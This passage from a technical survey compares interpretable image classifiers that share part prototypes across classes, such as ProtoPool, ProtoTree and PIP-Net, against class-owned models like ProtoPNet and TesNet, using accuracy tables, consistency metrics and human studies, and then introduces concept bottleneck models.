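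This guarantee applies only when the merged prototypes are close in feature space, but the merging rule is designed to find pairs that are not close. For those pairs, the only evidence that merging is safe is measured accuracy.

The team compared merging with two other ways of reaching the same number of prototypes. One was an ordinary ProtoPNet with fewer prototypes per class, such as two per species with ResNet-34. The other shared one set of prototypes among all classes from the start. The table shows accuracy on CUB in percent.

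| Version | ResNet-34, 400 prototypes | ResNet-152, 1,000 | DenseNet-121, 1,000 | DenseNet-161, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged after training | 74.7 | 73.6 | 74.7 | 76.5 |
| Class-owned (small ProtoPNet) | 72.6 | 71.5 | 46.2 | 70.8 |
| Shared from the start | 68.3 | 69.4 | 37.6 | 68.2 |

Merging was best on every backbone, but on ResNet-34 it still scored 4.5 points below Chen and colleagues' full ProtoPNet. The last row is only weak evidence that classes cannot learn common prototypes from the beginning, because that version differs in its training method as well as in when sharing begins. The team trained it with the classification error alone, without the cluster and separation costs, and connected every prototype to every class.

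### A decision tree over common prototypes

ProtoTree shares prototypes from the start by arranging them in a tree. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, placed one prototype at each branching point and a list of class probabilities at each end point, or leaf. An image goes right if it contains the prototype and left if not.

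During training, the image takes both branches to different degrees. The probability of going right is e^(−d), where d is the distance between the prototype and the closest cell. A distance of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.90 for going right and 0.10 for going left. Each leaf is weighted by the probability of reaching it, which is the product of the probabilities along its path. In Nauta and colleagues' example, the path to the scarlet tanager requires a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. If the probabilities of these three steps are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, the leaf's weight is 0.68. The class prediction is the weighted average of all the leaves' lists.

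For CUB, Nauta and colleagues began with a tree nine levels deep, which has 512 leaves and 511 prototypes. After training, most leaves predicted either one species or nearly all species with equal probability. They removed the uninformative leaves and the branches that led only to them, which left about 202 prototypes with no measurable loss of accuracy. For Stanford Cars, they pruned 2,047 prototypes to 195. Following only the most probable path gave the same answer as the full tree for 99.9% of bird photographs, so a user can check a prediction in eight steps on average and at most nine.

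The tree has roughly one prototype per class because of its shape. A tree with two branches at each branching point always has one fewer branching point than it has leaves, so a tree with one leaf for each of the 196 car models needs exactly 195 prototypes. The count is therefore weak evidence of how many different parts the cars or birds have.

How widely a prototype is shared depends on its position in the tree. The one at the top applies to all 200 species, while one just above two leaves may separate only two. Two parts of the tree cannot use the same prototype, so if a red chest matters among both small and large birds, the tree needs two copies of it.

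Nauta and colleagues noticed that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes harder to understand, probably because a single patch has to split the whole dataset in two. Some prototypes showed background, including a green leaf used to tell a gray catbird from a black tern, which the training photographs usually show against sky or water. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path can rely on absent parts. It could identify a sparrow by its lack of red feathers, a long beak and wide wings, although many other birds lack them too.

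### Filling slots from a common pool

ProtoPool uses only evidence from parts that are present in the image. Each class has ten slots, and the model learns during training which prototype from a shared pool fills each one. The pool has 202 prototypes for CUB and 195 for Stanford Cars, the same numbers as ProtoTree.

A choice between prototypes is hard to learn by gradient descent, because swapping one for another is a jump with nothing in between. ProtoPool therefore begins with a mixture. Each slot has a list of numbers q, one per prototype, and gives prototype i the share

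yᵢ = exp(qᵢ/τ + ηᵢ) / Σₘ exp(qₘ/τ + ηₘ)

Here η is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is a temperature that falls from 1 to 0.001 over 30 passes through the training data. This technique is called Gumbel-softmax. Without the noise, values of 2, 1 and 0.5 for three prototypes give shares of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first prototype's share exceeds 0.9999. Lowering the temperature therefore shifts the slot gradually from a mix of prototypes to almost entirely one.

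To discourage a class from filling all ten slots with the same prototype, Rymarczyk and colleagues add an orthogonality loss, which sums the cosine similarity between the lists of every two slots in a class. A pair of slots adds 1 to the loss if both have settled on the same prototype and 0 if they have settled on different ones.

ProtoPool calculates a prototype's concept score by subtracting its mean similarity across the image's cells from its maximum similarity, which discourages background prototypes. A prototype of blue sky may match nearly every cell, so its score would be close to 0. In one of Rymarczyk and colleagues' examples, a prototype of black and white wing stripes has a maximum of 6.10 and a mean of 0.52, for a score of 5.58.

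Removing these components one at a time gave the following accuracies in percent with ResNet-50, a larger backbone.

| Version | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 |
| Maximum only, without subtracting the mean | 85.3 | 88.8 |
| Without the orthogonality loss | 82.4 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary softmax instead of Gumbel-softmax | 80.3 | 64.5 |
| Ordinary softmax and no orthogonality loss | 65.1 | 30.8 |

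Subtracting the mean made almost no difference to accuracy, though people in a user study rated the resulting prototypes as more salient. How prototypes were assigned to slots mattered far more. With an ordinary softmax, slots kept mixtures of many prototypes, and the prototypes tended to converge to a single point in feature space. This helps explain why sharing from the start did poorly in the ProtoPShare experiment. ProtoPool also shares from the start, but it reaches 80.3% accuracy with ResNet-34 and half as many prototypes.

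ProtoPool partly keeps the idea that classes own prototypes. Its loss retains the cluster and separation costs, with separation weighted a tenth as heavily as cluster, so training still discourages a prototype from matching classes that do not use it. Projection can draw on patches from any class that uses the prototype. The prototypes have no names, but Rymarczyk and colleagues named some afterwards by looking up CUB's attribute labels for the five closest patches.

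#### How many classes share a prototype

Rymarczyk and colleagues report inconsistent figures for how many classes share a prototype. For five training runs on Stanford Cars with ResNet-50, they write that most prototypes are shared by five classes and some by more than thirty, but they also give an average of 2.73 classes per prototype. If more than half of the prototypes were shared by five classes and each of the others was used by at least one, the average would be above 3, even if none were shared by more than thirty.

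The model's design suggests a higher number than either. With 196 classes and ten slots each, 195 prototypes must fill 1,960 slots. If each class fills its slots with ten different prototypes, as the orthogonality loss encourages, the average prototype serves about ten classes. An average of 2.73 would mean a typical class uses fewer than three different prototypes.

Empty slots could account for part of the gap. At test time, a slot uses a prototype only if that prototype's share is above 0.5, so a slot that is still undecided uses none. But Rymarczyk and colleagues show that nearly all shares in the complete model end close to 0 or 1. The figure of 2.73 may describe some other quantity, such as the number of prototypes that two classes have in common. One illustrated prototype, a convex tailgate, is shared by nine car models, which is consistent with the calculation from the slots. Classes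 clearly do share prototypes, but the average number of classes per prototype is uncertain by a factor of almost four.

### Learning parts before classes

Class labels can lead a model to separate things that look alike, as in the eye example, or to group things that look different. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second problem with clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy whenever the sun or a dog is present. A model that learns only from the labels "happy" and "not happy" can use a single prototype that responds to both the sun and the dog. Its predictions are correct, but no person would regard the two as the same part. The risk is greater when a model has few prototypes, as models that share them across classes do.

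PIP-Net therefore learns its parts before it uses any class labels. Its prototypes are the channels of the backbone, of which ResNet-50 has 2,048 and ConvNeXt-tiny, a newer convolutional network, has 768. A softmax over the channels makes each cell's values add up to 1, so each cell belongs mainly to one prototype. A prototype's concept score is its highest value in any cell.

Training begins with two altered copies of each photograph, for example with different brightness or contrast. The same cell in both copies should belong to the same prototype, since a person would still see the same part. If z′ and z″ are the cell's values in the two copies, the alignment loss is the average of −log(z′ · z″) over all cells. For values of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0), the dot product is 0.74 and the loss is 0.30. The loss reaches 0 only if the cell belongs entirely to the same prototype in both copies.

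The backbone could satisfy this loss by assigning every cell of every image to one prototype. A second loss prevents that. For each prototype, it adds up the concept scores in a batch of images, applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1, and takes the negative logarithm. The loss is large for a prototype that is absent from the batch. One clear appearance reduces it to 0.27, and three reduce it to below 0.01, so prototypes for rare parts are not forced to appear as often as prototypes for common ones such as sky.

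After ten passes of this pretraining, Nauta and colleagues add the class labels and train the whole network for 60 more. The class layer's weights cannot be negative. During training, the network uses log(s² + 1) in place of the class score s, which reduces the benefit of large scores and drives most weights to zero. A picture with none of the learned parts gets scores near 0 for every class, so the model can leave it unclassified.

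This process determines the number of prototypes, which is not set in advance. On CUB, 495 of PIP-Net's 768 prototypes kept at least one class weight with ConvNeXt, and accuracy was 84.3%. With ResNet-50, 731 prototypes did, and accuracy was 82.0%. On Stanford Cars, PIP-Net reached 88.2% with ConvNeXt and 515 prototypes, and 86.5% with ResNet-50 and 669 prototypes. For an average bird photograph, the ConvNeXt version finds only four prototypes that count toward the predicted species.

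PIP-Net allows every class to use every prototype, but because it keeps few nonzero weights, the average prototype serves only a couple of species. On CUB with ConvNeXt, 99.3% of the 768 × 200 weights are zero, which leaves about 1,075 for 495 prototypes, or roughly two species each. With ResNet-50, the average is somewhat below two.

### Comparing the models on one backbone

The accuracies in the original papers are not directly comparable, because the backbones differ in size and training. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert report 82.2% for ProtoTree on CUB against 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, while ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. PIP-Net's CUB results also rely on iNaturalist (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023, *Supplementary material for PIP-Net*). With the same 202 prototypes,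 ProtoPool's accuracy rises from 80.3% on the smaller backbone to 85.5% on the ResNet-50 with iNaturalist training, where it is 3.3 points ahead of ProtoTree.

A fair test of sharing also needs a strong model without it. TesNet, from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, keeps ten vectors for each class and makes the classes more distinct than ProtoPNet does. One loss makes the ten vectors of a class perpendicular to one another, so that they describe different parts. A second loss treats the ten vectors as axes of a subspace, the set of all their combinations, and pushes the subspaces of different classes apart. The distance between two classes is

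d = ‖B₁ᵀB₁ − B₂ᵀB₂‖ / √2

where each row of B₁ or B₂ is one of that class's vectors, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is 0 if two classes have the same subspace and √10, or about 3.16, if every vector of one is perpendicular to every vector of the other. The backbone's features have 64 dimensions in this model, which leaves room for at most six fully separate classes. The 200 species must therefore overlap, and the loss spreads them out as far as possible. Wang and colleagues found that the resulting vectors were nearly uncorrelated, while ProtoPNet's were correlated with one another.

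The table gives results for ResNet-34. The prototype models' results come from Rymarczyk and colleagues' comparison, except for TesNet's accuracy on cars. That figure and the plain network's results come from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Prototypes | CUB prototypes | CUB accuracy (%) | Cars prototypes | Cars accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | Partly shared | 202 | 80.3 | 195 | 89.3 |
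| ProtoPShare | Partly shared | 400 | 74.7 | 480 | 86.4 |
| ProtoPNet | Class-owned | 1,655 | 79.5 | 1,960 | 86.1 |
| TesNet | Class-owned | 2,000 | 82.7 | 1,960 | 90.9 |
| Plain ResNet-34 | None | – | 82.2 | – | 92.6 |

Rymarczyk and colleagues list TesNet's accuracy on cars as 92.6%, but in Wang and colleagues' own table that figure belongs to the plain network, and TesNet has 90.9%. The correction reduces TesNet's lead over ProtoPool from 3.3 percentage points to 1.6.

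On birds, ProtoPool is 0.8 points more accurate than ProtoPNet with about an eighth of the prototypes. That lead is too small to show that sharing prototypes improves accuracy, because ProtoPNet's result on this backbone varies by about as much between papers, from 78.6% in Wang and colleagues' test to 79.5% here. On cars, ProtoPool leads by 3.2 points, but the lead would fall to 0.5 using the 88.8% that Wang and colleagues measured for ProtoPNet.

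How well the small pool works also depends on the backbone. With DenseNet-121, Rymarczyk and colleagues report accuracies on CUB of 73.6% for ProtoPool, 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 84.8% for TesNet. With DenseNet-161, the figures are 80.3%, 79.9% and 84.6%. TesNet scores higher than ProtoPool on all four backbones for which both have CUB results, by 1.3 to 11.2 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues' own experiments suggest why. With ResNet-34, a version of TesNet without its two new losses scored 80.7% on CUB. Making the vectors within each class perpendicular raised this to 81.1%, and pushing the classes apart raised it to 82.8%. The larger gain came from the loss that discourages classes from having anything in common. Enlarging ProtoPool's pool does not make up the difference, since accuracy stops rising at around 200 prototypes. Rymarczyk and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they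 suspect that the prototypes become entangled and suggest trying TesNet's perpendicular vectors.

Sharing did give people a much shorter list of prototypes to read, and it linked classes explicitly. After merging, for instance, the coupé and convertible versions of the Audi S5 share four prototypes, while the coupé and an Acura sedan share none.

A shorter list of prototypes is easier to understand only if each prototype stands for one thing. Nauta and colleagues tested this on CUB by taking the ten patches that best match each prototype and measuring the share that contain the same body part. This share, called purity, is 1 when all ten do.

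| Model | Backbone | Prototypes in the model | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt-tiny | 495 | 0.93 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 731 | 0.65 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 2,000 | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 400 | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 202 | 0.36 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 202 | 0.14 |

Among the four older models, purity falls as the number of prototypes falls. This fits the example of the sun and the dog, since a model with few prototypes is more likely to use one for several things. But PIP-Net also shares its prototypes and has the purest ones, so shared prototypes can still be pure. Its pretraining does not fully explain this, because the ResNet version had a purity of only 0.29 before Nauta and colleagues added class labels. PIP-Net also divides the image into a finer grid, 28 × 28 cells for ResNet-50 instead of 7 × 7, which makes it easier to pick out a single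 part.

Even when a prototype has high purity, a person may not be able to say what it means. All ten patches may show a wing without revealing whether the model responds to its colour, its stripes or its outline. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often encounter parts with no clear concept. The prototypes in such networks also usually concentrate on a few repeated concepts, according to Zhu, Fan and colleagues in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, so even a short list can contain the same part more than once.

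## How prototypes have been tested, 2020 to 2025

A prototype is useful to a reader only if the displayed patch shows what the model responds to. Chen and colleagues wrote that the patches closest to a ProtoPNet prototype generally all show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses, and gave examples. Other groups then tested this claim, first by altering photographs and later with part annotations and human participants.

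### Altering the photographs

To find out which visual properties a prototype responds to, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, made five altered versions of each bird photograph. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or the contrast, warped the shapes, or smoothed the texture. The importance of a property is the drop in the prototype's score at the same place in the image:

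importance = score on the original − score on the altered version

If a score of 4.0 falls to 1.5 when the hue shifts and to 3.8 when the shapes warp, hue has an importance of 2.5 and shape has an importance of 0.2. To measure a prototype's overall sensitivity, the method averages these drops over the training images, giving more weight to images in which the prototype's original score was high. The drops are comparable because all five alterations change the backbone's features by the same average distance.

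Nauta and colleagues found that the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes in a ProtoPNet trained on CUB. For a prototype that showed a red webbed foot, hue mattered much more than shape, and the closest matches from other species had red feet. Another prototype appeared to show a red eye, but hue mattered little. It matched dark and light stripes around the eye, including those of black-eyed birds. They also found 63 pairs of identical prototypes assigned to the same species, and 93 pairs that were nearly identical.

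Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They found failures in both directions.

In the first experiment, the researchers searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would move a prototype's best match to a different part of the image. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is very hard to see. In their examples, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the stomach, while the predicted species stayed correct. They tested the five highest-scoring prototypes on each of 200 photographs. The best match moved for at least one of the five in 99.5% of photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the network on such altered images reduced these rates to 34.0%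 and 27.0%, but lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Such changes do not arise by accident, and ordinary networks are vulnerable to them too. In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used a more realistic disturbance. They applied strong JPEG compression to all photographs of 100 randomly chosen species and left the other 100 species unchanged. The ResNet-34 version reached 82.1% accuracy on test photographs treated the same way, but only 46.1% on the originals. Compression had become a clue to the species, but the explanation still highlighted a patch of the bird and did not show that compression mattered. When the researchers instead compressed random training images of every species, accuracy was 76.6% on the treated test set and 77.7% on the originals.

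### Consistency and stability scores

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, introduced two scores that address these concerns without human judges. For each test image of a prototype's class, they draw a 72 × 72 pixel box around the point where the prototype matches best and note which of CUB's 15 annotated parts lie inside it. A prototype is consistent if the same part lies in the box in at least 80% of these images. A model's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

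A prototype's stability is the share of images in which its box, redrawn after random noise is added to the image, contains exactly the same parts as before. The model's stability score is the average over its prototypes.

In this invented example, a prototype has five test images:

| Test image | Parts in the box | Parts in the box after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak | beak |
| 2 | beak | beak, crown |
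| 3 | beak | beak |
| 4 | tail | tail |
| 5 | tail | belly |

The beak appears in three of the five boxes (60%) and the tail in two (40%). Neither reaches 80%, so the prototype is not consistent. Its stability is 60%, because the parts stay the same in images 1, 3 and 4. If the prototype had also landed on the beak in image 4, it would have passed the consistency test despite landing on the tail in image 5.

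The table gives the range of results on CUB, in percent, across five backbones. Deformable ProtoPNet is a variant whose prototypes are made of several pieces that can move relative to one another.

| Model | Prototypes | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | Partly shared | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | Class-owned | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
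| ProtoPool | Partly shared | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Class-owned | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | Class-owned | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| Huang and colleagues' model | Class-owned | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

Most ProtoPNet prototypes fail the consistency test on each of the five backbones. ProtoPool does better than ProtoPNet on all five, and TesNet does better still, so whether classes share prototypes does not explain the ranking. The scores also don't measure whether a prototype marks the same part across classes, which is the most important question about sharing. The formulas assign each prototype to one class and use only that class's images, so they cannot detect a prototype that lands on the beak in one species and on the tail in another.

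ProtoPool reached 81.5% accuracy with DenseNet-121 in this comparison, but Rymarczyk and colleagues had reported only 73.6%. The small pool's earlier poor result with that backbone may therefore have come from the training rather than from sharing prototypes.

Huang and colleagues provided more direct evidence about the relation between classes by changing their own model. ProtoPNet discourages similar prototypes in different classes, as in the example of the two sparrows' eyes. They removed the connections between each class and other classes' prototypes. With ResNet-34, the average prototype then had 8.5 close counterparts in other classes, up from 3.9. Consistency rose from 52.9% to 67.5%, and accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.6%. Prototypes thus became more reliable once similar species could have similar ones, even though the classes still had separate vectors.

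### Asking people

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) reported the first large human study in *HIVE*. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that explain predictions with heatmaps, in 19 studies with 50 Mechanical Turk workers each, 950 in all. Participants did not see the names of the species, so they had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. In a harder task, they saw four candidate predictions for a photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. On photographs that the models had classified correctly, participants succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree, and 71.2% with GradCAM, a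 heatmap method for ordinary networks. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

ProtoTree's poor result is not good evidence against sharing. Kim and colleagues had to reduce its explanation to the last two steps of the tree because the full version overwhelmed people in trial runs. Participants understood decision trees, and 86.5% of their answers about a simple example were correct, but they had trouble with the prototypes. Their ratings of how well a prototype matched the photograph correlated at only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either.

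Smaller studies also had mixed results. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. The prototypes came from 30 ImageNet classes, whose objects are more familiar than bird species.

Rymarczyk and colleagues ran their own study, in which people rated how salient the highlighted features were in ProtoPool, ProtoTree and a version of ProtoPool that did not subtract the average similarity. People rated ProtoPool's features the most salient. All three models share prototypes, so the study tests the similarity measure, not sharing. People can also find a feature salient without knowing what it represents in the model.

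### The study that compared ProtoPool with ProtoPNet

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for asking for fine-grained ratings, which people use differently. Their Mechanical Turk workers mostly made pairwise choices instead. The workers judged models with a ResNet-18 backbone, trained on birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and their relatives.

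- **Clear prototype.** Workers saw two prototypes from different models and marked one, both or neither as showing a relevant, identifying part. This test covered 1,304 pairs.
- **Similar match.** Workers saw prototypes beside the regions they had matched in new photographs, and marked the cases where the two showed the same thing. This test covered 1,984 comparisons.
- **Predictable decision.** Workers saw the ten highest-scoring prototypes for a photograph, with numbers in place of class names, and guessed which class the model had chosen. This test covered 607 explanations.

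The table shows the percentage of favourable or correct answers. SPARROW is a version of ProtoPNet with extra losses that keep prototypes distinct and narrow.

| Model | Clear prototype | Similar match | Predictable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
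| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

People judged each model's matches to be right less than half the time. ProtoPool stands out only in the last column, where it scores 47 points lower than ProtoPNet.

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on transferring prototypes to new tasks, cites the user study by Davoodi and colleagues as showing that ProtoPool's reuse of prototypes across classes made it significantly less interpretable than ProtoPNet. Neither HIVE nor ProtoPool's own study compared the two methods, because HIVE did not include ProtoPool and ProtoPool's study did not include ProtoPNet.

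Davoodi and colleagues also blame the assignment of several classes to each prototype, but their study does not separate the effect of sharing from the effects of ProtoPool's other features. ProtoPool uses a different similarity measure and has about a tenth as many prototypes. It was poorly trained on cars, where it reached 49.5% accuracy, while every other classifier reached at least 70%.

How the classes were shown to the workers matters even more. Each ProtoPNet prototype was labelled with the number of its one class, and the instructions explained that the model's choice depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. A worker could therefore get most answers right by counting how often each number appeared, without looking at the birds. Each ProtoPool prototype was labelled with the numbers of its top three classes. If a typical prototype serves about ten species, as the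 number of slots in ProtoPool implies, the right number would often be missing. The 47-point gap therefore partly measures how hard it is to label a shared prototype.

That difficulty is a real drawback of sharing, since any user of ProtoPool would face it. Davoodi and colleagues also report a finding that doesn't depend on labels. When they kept only the ten highest-scoring prototypes for each bird photograph, only 12% of ProtoPool's predictions stayed the same. With 100 of the 202 prototypes, only 39% did. ProtoPNet could usually reach the same decision with relatively few prototypes. The workers saw only photographs for which ten prototypes were enough, so the test left out most of ProtoPool's decisions, including those that are hardest to explain.

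None of these studies isolated the effect of sharing. That would require training the same model with and without sharing, keeping the similarity measure and the number of prototypes per class fixed, and showing people both versions.

### Three models on common metrics

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 automatic metrics. All three models used a ResNet-50 backbone and a 7 × 7 grid. The datasets included images of birds and cars, as well as NICO, a set of images of ten kinds of animals that they split so that the backgrounds differed between training and test images. On Animals with Attributes 2, the models predicted 49 visible attributes instead of the animal.

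One metric counts the active prototypes in a photograph, meaning those with at least a tenth of the highest prototype's score.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%): ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net | Active prototypes: ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.2 | 67.3 | 74.0 | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Stanford Cars | 82.6 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 1,198 | 170 | 69 |
| NICO | 90.0 | 89.9 | 91.4 | 16 | 3 | 71 |
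| Animals with Attributes 2 | 43.9 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 184 | 88 | 70 |

On CUB, an average photograph activates 168 of ProtoPool's 205 prototypes, which fits the finding that ten prototypes are rarely enough to determine the prediction. ProtoPool's designers meant it to reason only from parts that are present, but the final adjustment of the last layer reintroduced negative evidence. The model had 54 negative class weights for every 100 positive ones, compared with 25 for ProtoPNet.

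On CUB, ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped with the background most, PIP-Net's less, and ProtoPNet's least. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that this is because many species appear against the same leaves and sky, which makes background a good shared prototype. In example images from the two other animal datasets, however, ProtoPool's prototypes were centred on the animals about as well as ProtoPNet's, while PIP-Net's tended to fall on the background. Both ProtoPool and PIP-Net share prototypes, so sharing alone does not determine whether prototypes fall on the animal or the background.

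ProtoPool was also more robust than ProtoPNet to noise, blur and colour changes on those two datasets. PIP-Net was the most stable of the three, as expected, since it learns its parts by comparing altered copies of a photograph. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that shared prototypes are better suited to predicting attributes than to telling similar species apart.

Consistency was low for all three models, with PIP-Net slightly ahead, but the scores are hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues use the part that a prototype covers most often, whereas this version of the measure averages over parts. If the average includes all 15 parts, a prototype that always covers the beak and nothing else scores only 0.07.

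### Where metrics and people disagree

TesNet's prototypes do better than ProtoPNet's in both metrics and human evaluations, but the two kinds of test rank the two older sharing models differently. ProtoTree has the lowest consistency on all five backbones and the lowest purity in Nauta and colleagues' comparison, yet workers found nearly 90% of its prototypes clear. These results are compatible because the workers judged a single training patch, while consistency and purity depend on what else the prototype matches. A patch can clearly show a beak even if the prototype matches tails in other images. When the workers also saw the matches, ProtoTree's advantage over ProtoPNet disappeared.

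ProtoPool's results are harder to explain. It is more consistent than ProtoPNet on every backbone, but people thought its matches looked less similar. The consistency score checks only where a match falls, so it counts two wings as the same part even if one is striped and the other plain, but a person would notice the difference. Training quality may also matter. Huang and colleagues' ProtoPool reached 78% to 82% accuracy on birds, while the less favourable results come from versions that did much worse on at least one dataset. Huang and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's consistency rises during training, so a poorly trained model may have worse prototypes whether or not its classes share them.

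## Concept bottleneck models and information leakage, 2020 to 2026

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) starts from named concepts, unlike a prototype network, where people have to work out what each part means. In the 2020 design by Koh and colleagues, the classifier's only input is one score per concept, and every class can use every score. But a "yellow belly" score is shared across species only if it carries the same information whichever bird is in the picture. From 2021, several groups found that concept scores often carry information beyond the named concept.

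### Three ways to train the model

The model has a concept predictor g, which turns an image into concept scores, and a label predictor f, which turns the scores into a class. For CUB, Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3, a convolutional backbone, with 112 outputs as g and a single linear layer as f.

Training uses two kinds of loss. If the model gives a concept the probability p, the concept loss is −log p when the label is "present" and −log(1 − p) when it is "absent". The class loss is −log of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

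- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to predict the class from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives predicted scores for the first time.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the scores that g predicts.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising class loss + λ · (sum of the concept losses).

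The number λ sets the weight of each concept's loss relative to the class loss. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary network trained without the concept labels, and as λ grows, training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01 for CUB.

Another experiment used 36,369 knee X-rays. The model predicts the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. The table gives accuracy for CUB and root mean square error for the X-rays (lower error is better).

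| Model | CUB accuracy (%) | X-ray error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 76.0 | 0.435 |
| Sequential CBM | 75.7 | 0.418 |
| Joint CBM | 80.1 | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 82.5 | 0.441 |
| Ordinary network with concepts as an extra task | 83.8 | 0.425 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance, and a sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network trained on all of it. On CUB, the joint model came within 2.4 percentage points of the ordinary network. The bottleneck may have reduced performance by more than this, because the network in the last row, which learned from the same concept labels but did not have to pass its decision through them, beat the joint CBM by 3.7 points.

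### Correcting the scores

To simulate interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values and reran f. On the X-rays, correcting the two most useful concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

In the sequential and joint models for CUB, f receives unbounded scores, and a probability of exactly 1 would correspond to an infinite score. To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues therefore set its score to the 95th percentile of its scores on the training images if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They corrected related concepts together, because a birder who looks at a wing sees its colour and does not answer a separate question about each possible colour.

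The independent model gained most from corrections on both datasets. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, the same kind of values a user supplies. On CUB, the joint model was the most accurate of the three without corrections, but corrections did not improve it. They did help when Koh and colleagues gave the label predictor f probabilities between 0 and 1 instead of unbounded scores, but accuracy without corrections then fell from 80.1% to 77.6%. On the X-rays, they also trained a joint model with λ reduced from 1 to 0.01, and replacing its concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse. True values should have helped if f had been using each score as a measure of the concept it was named after.

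### One list of labels for each species

The CUB labels make such problems harder to detect. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all photographs of a species the same labels, then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which reduced the list from 312 to 112. This filter excludes any mark found on a single species, so every remaining concept is shared. On average, a concept belongs to roughly 20 species, because about one label in ten is present.

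This invented example shows what the vote does to "red belly" in five photographs of cardinals, whose females are mostly buff.

| Photograph | What a person can see | Worker's label | Label after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal 1, male | Red belly | Present | Present |
| Cardinal 2, male | Red belly | Present | Present |
| Cardinal 3, male | Red belly | Present | Present |
| Cardinal 4, female | Buff belly | Absent | Present |
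| Cardinal 5, male | Branch in front of the belly | Absent | Present |

As in Animals with Attributes, a model that recognises the species can assign "red belly" and the other 111 labels without using the belly's appearance. It will score better on photographs 4 and 5 than a model that reports what is visible. Koh and colleagues call the shared labels an approximation that is mostly true, except when parts are hidden or when birds of the same species differ by sex or age.

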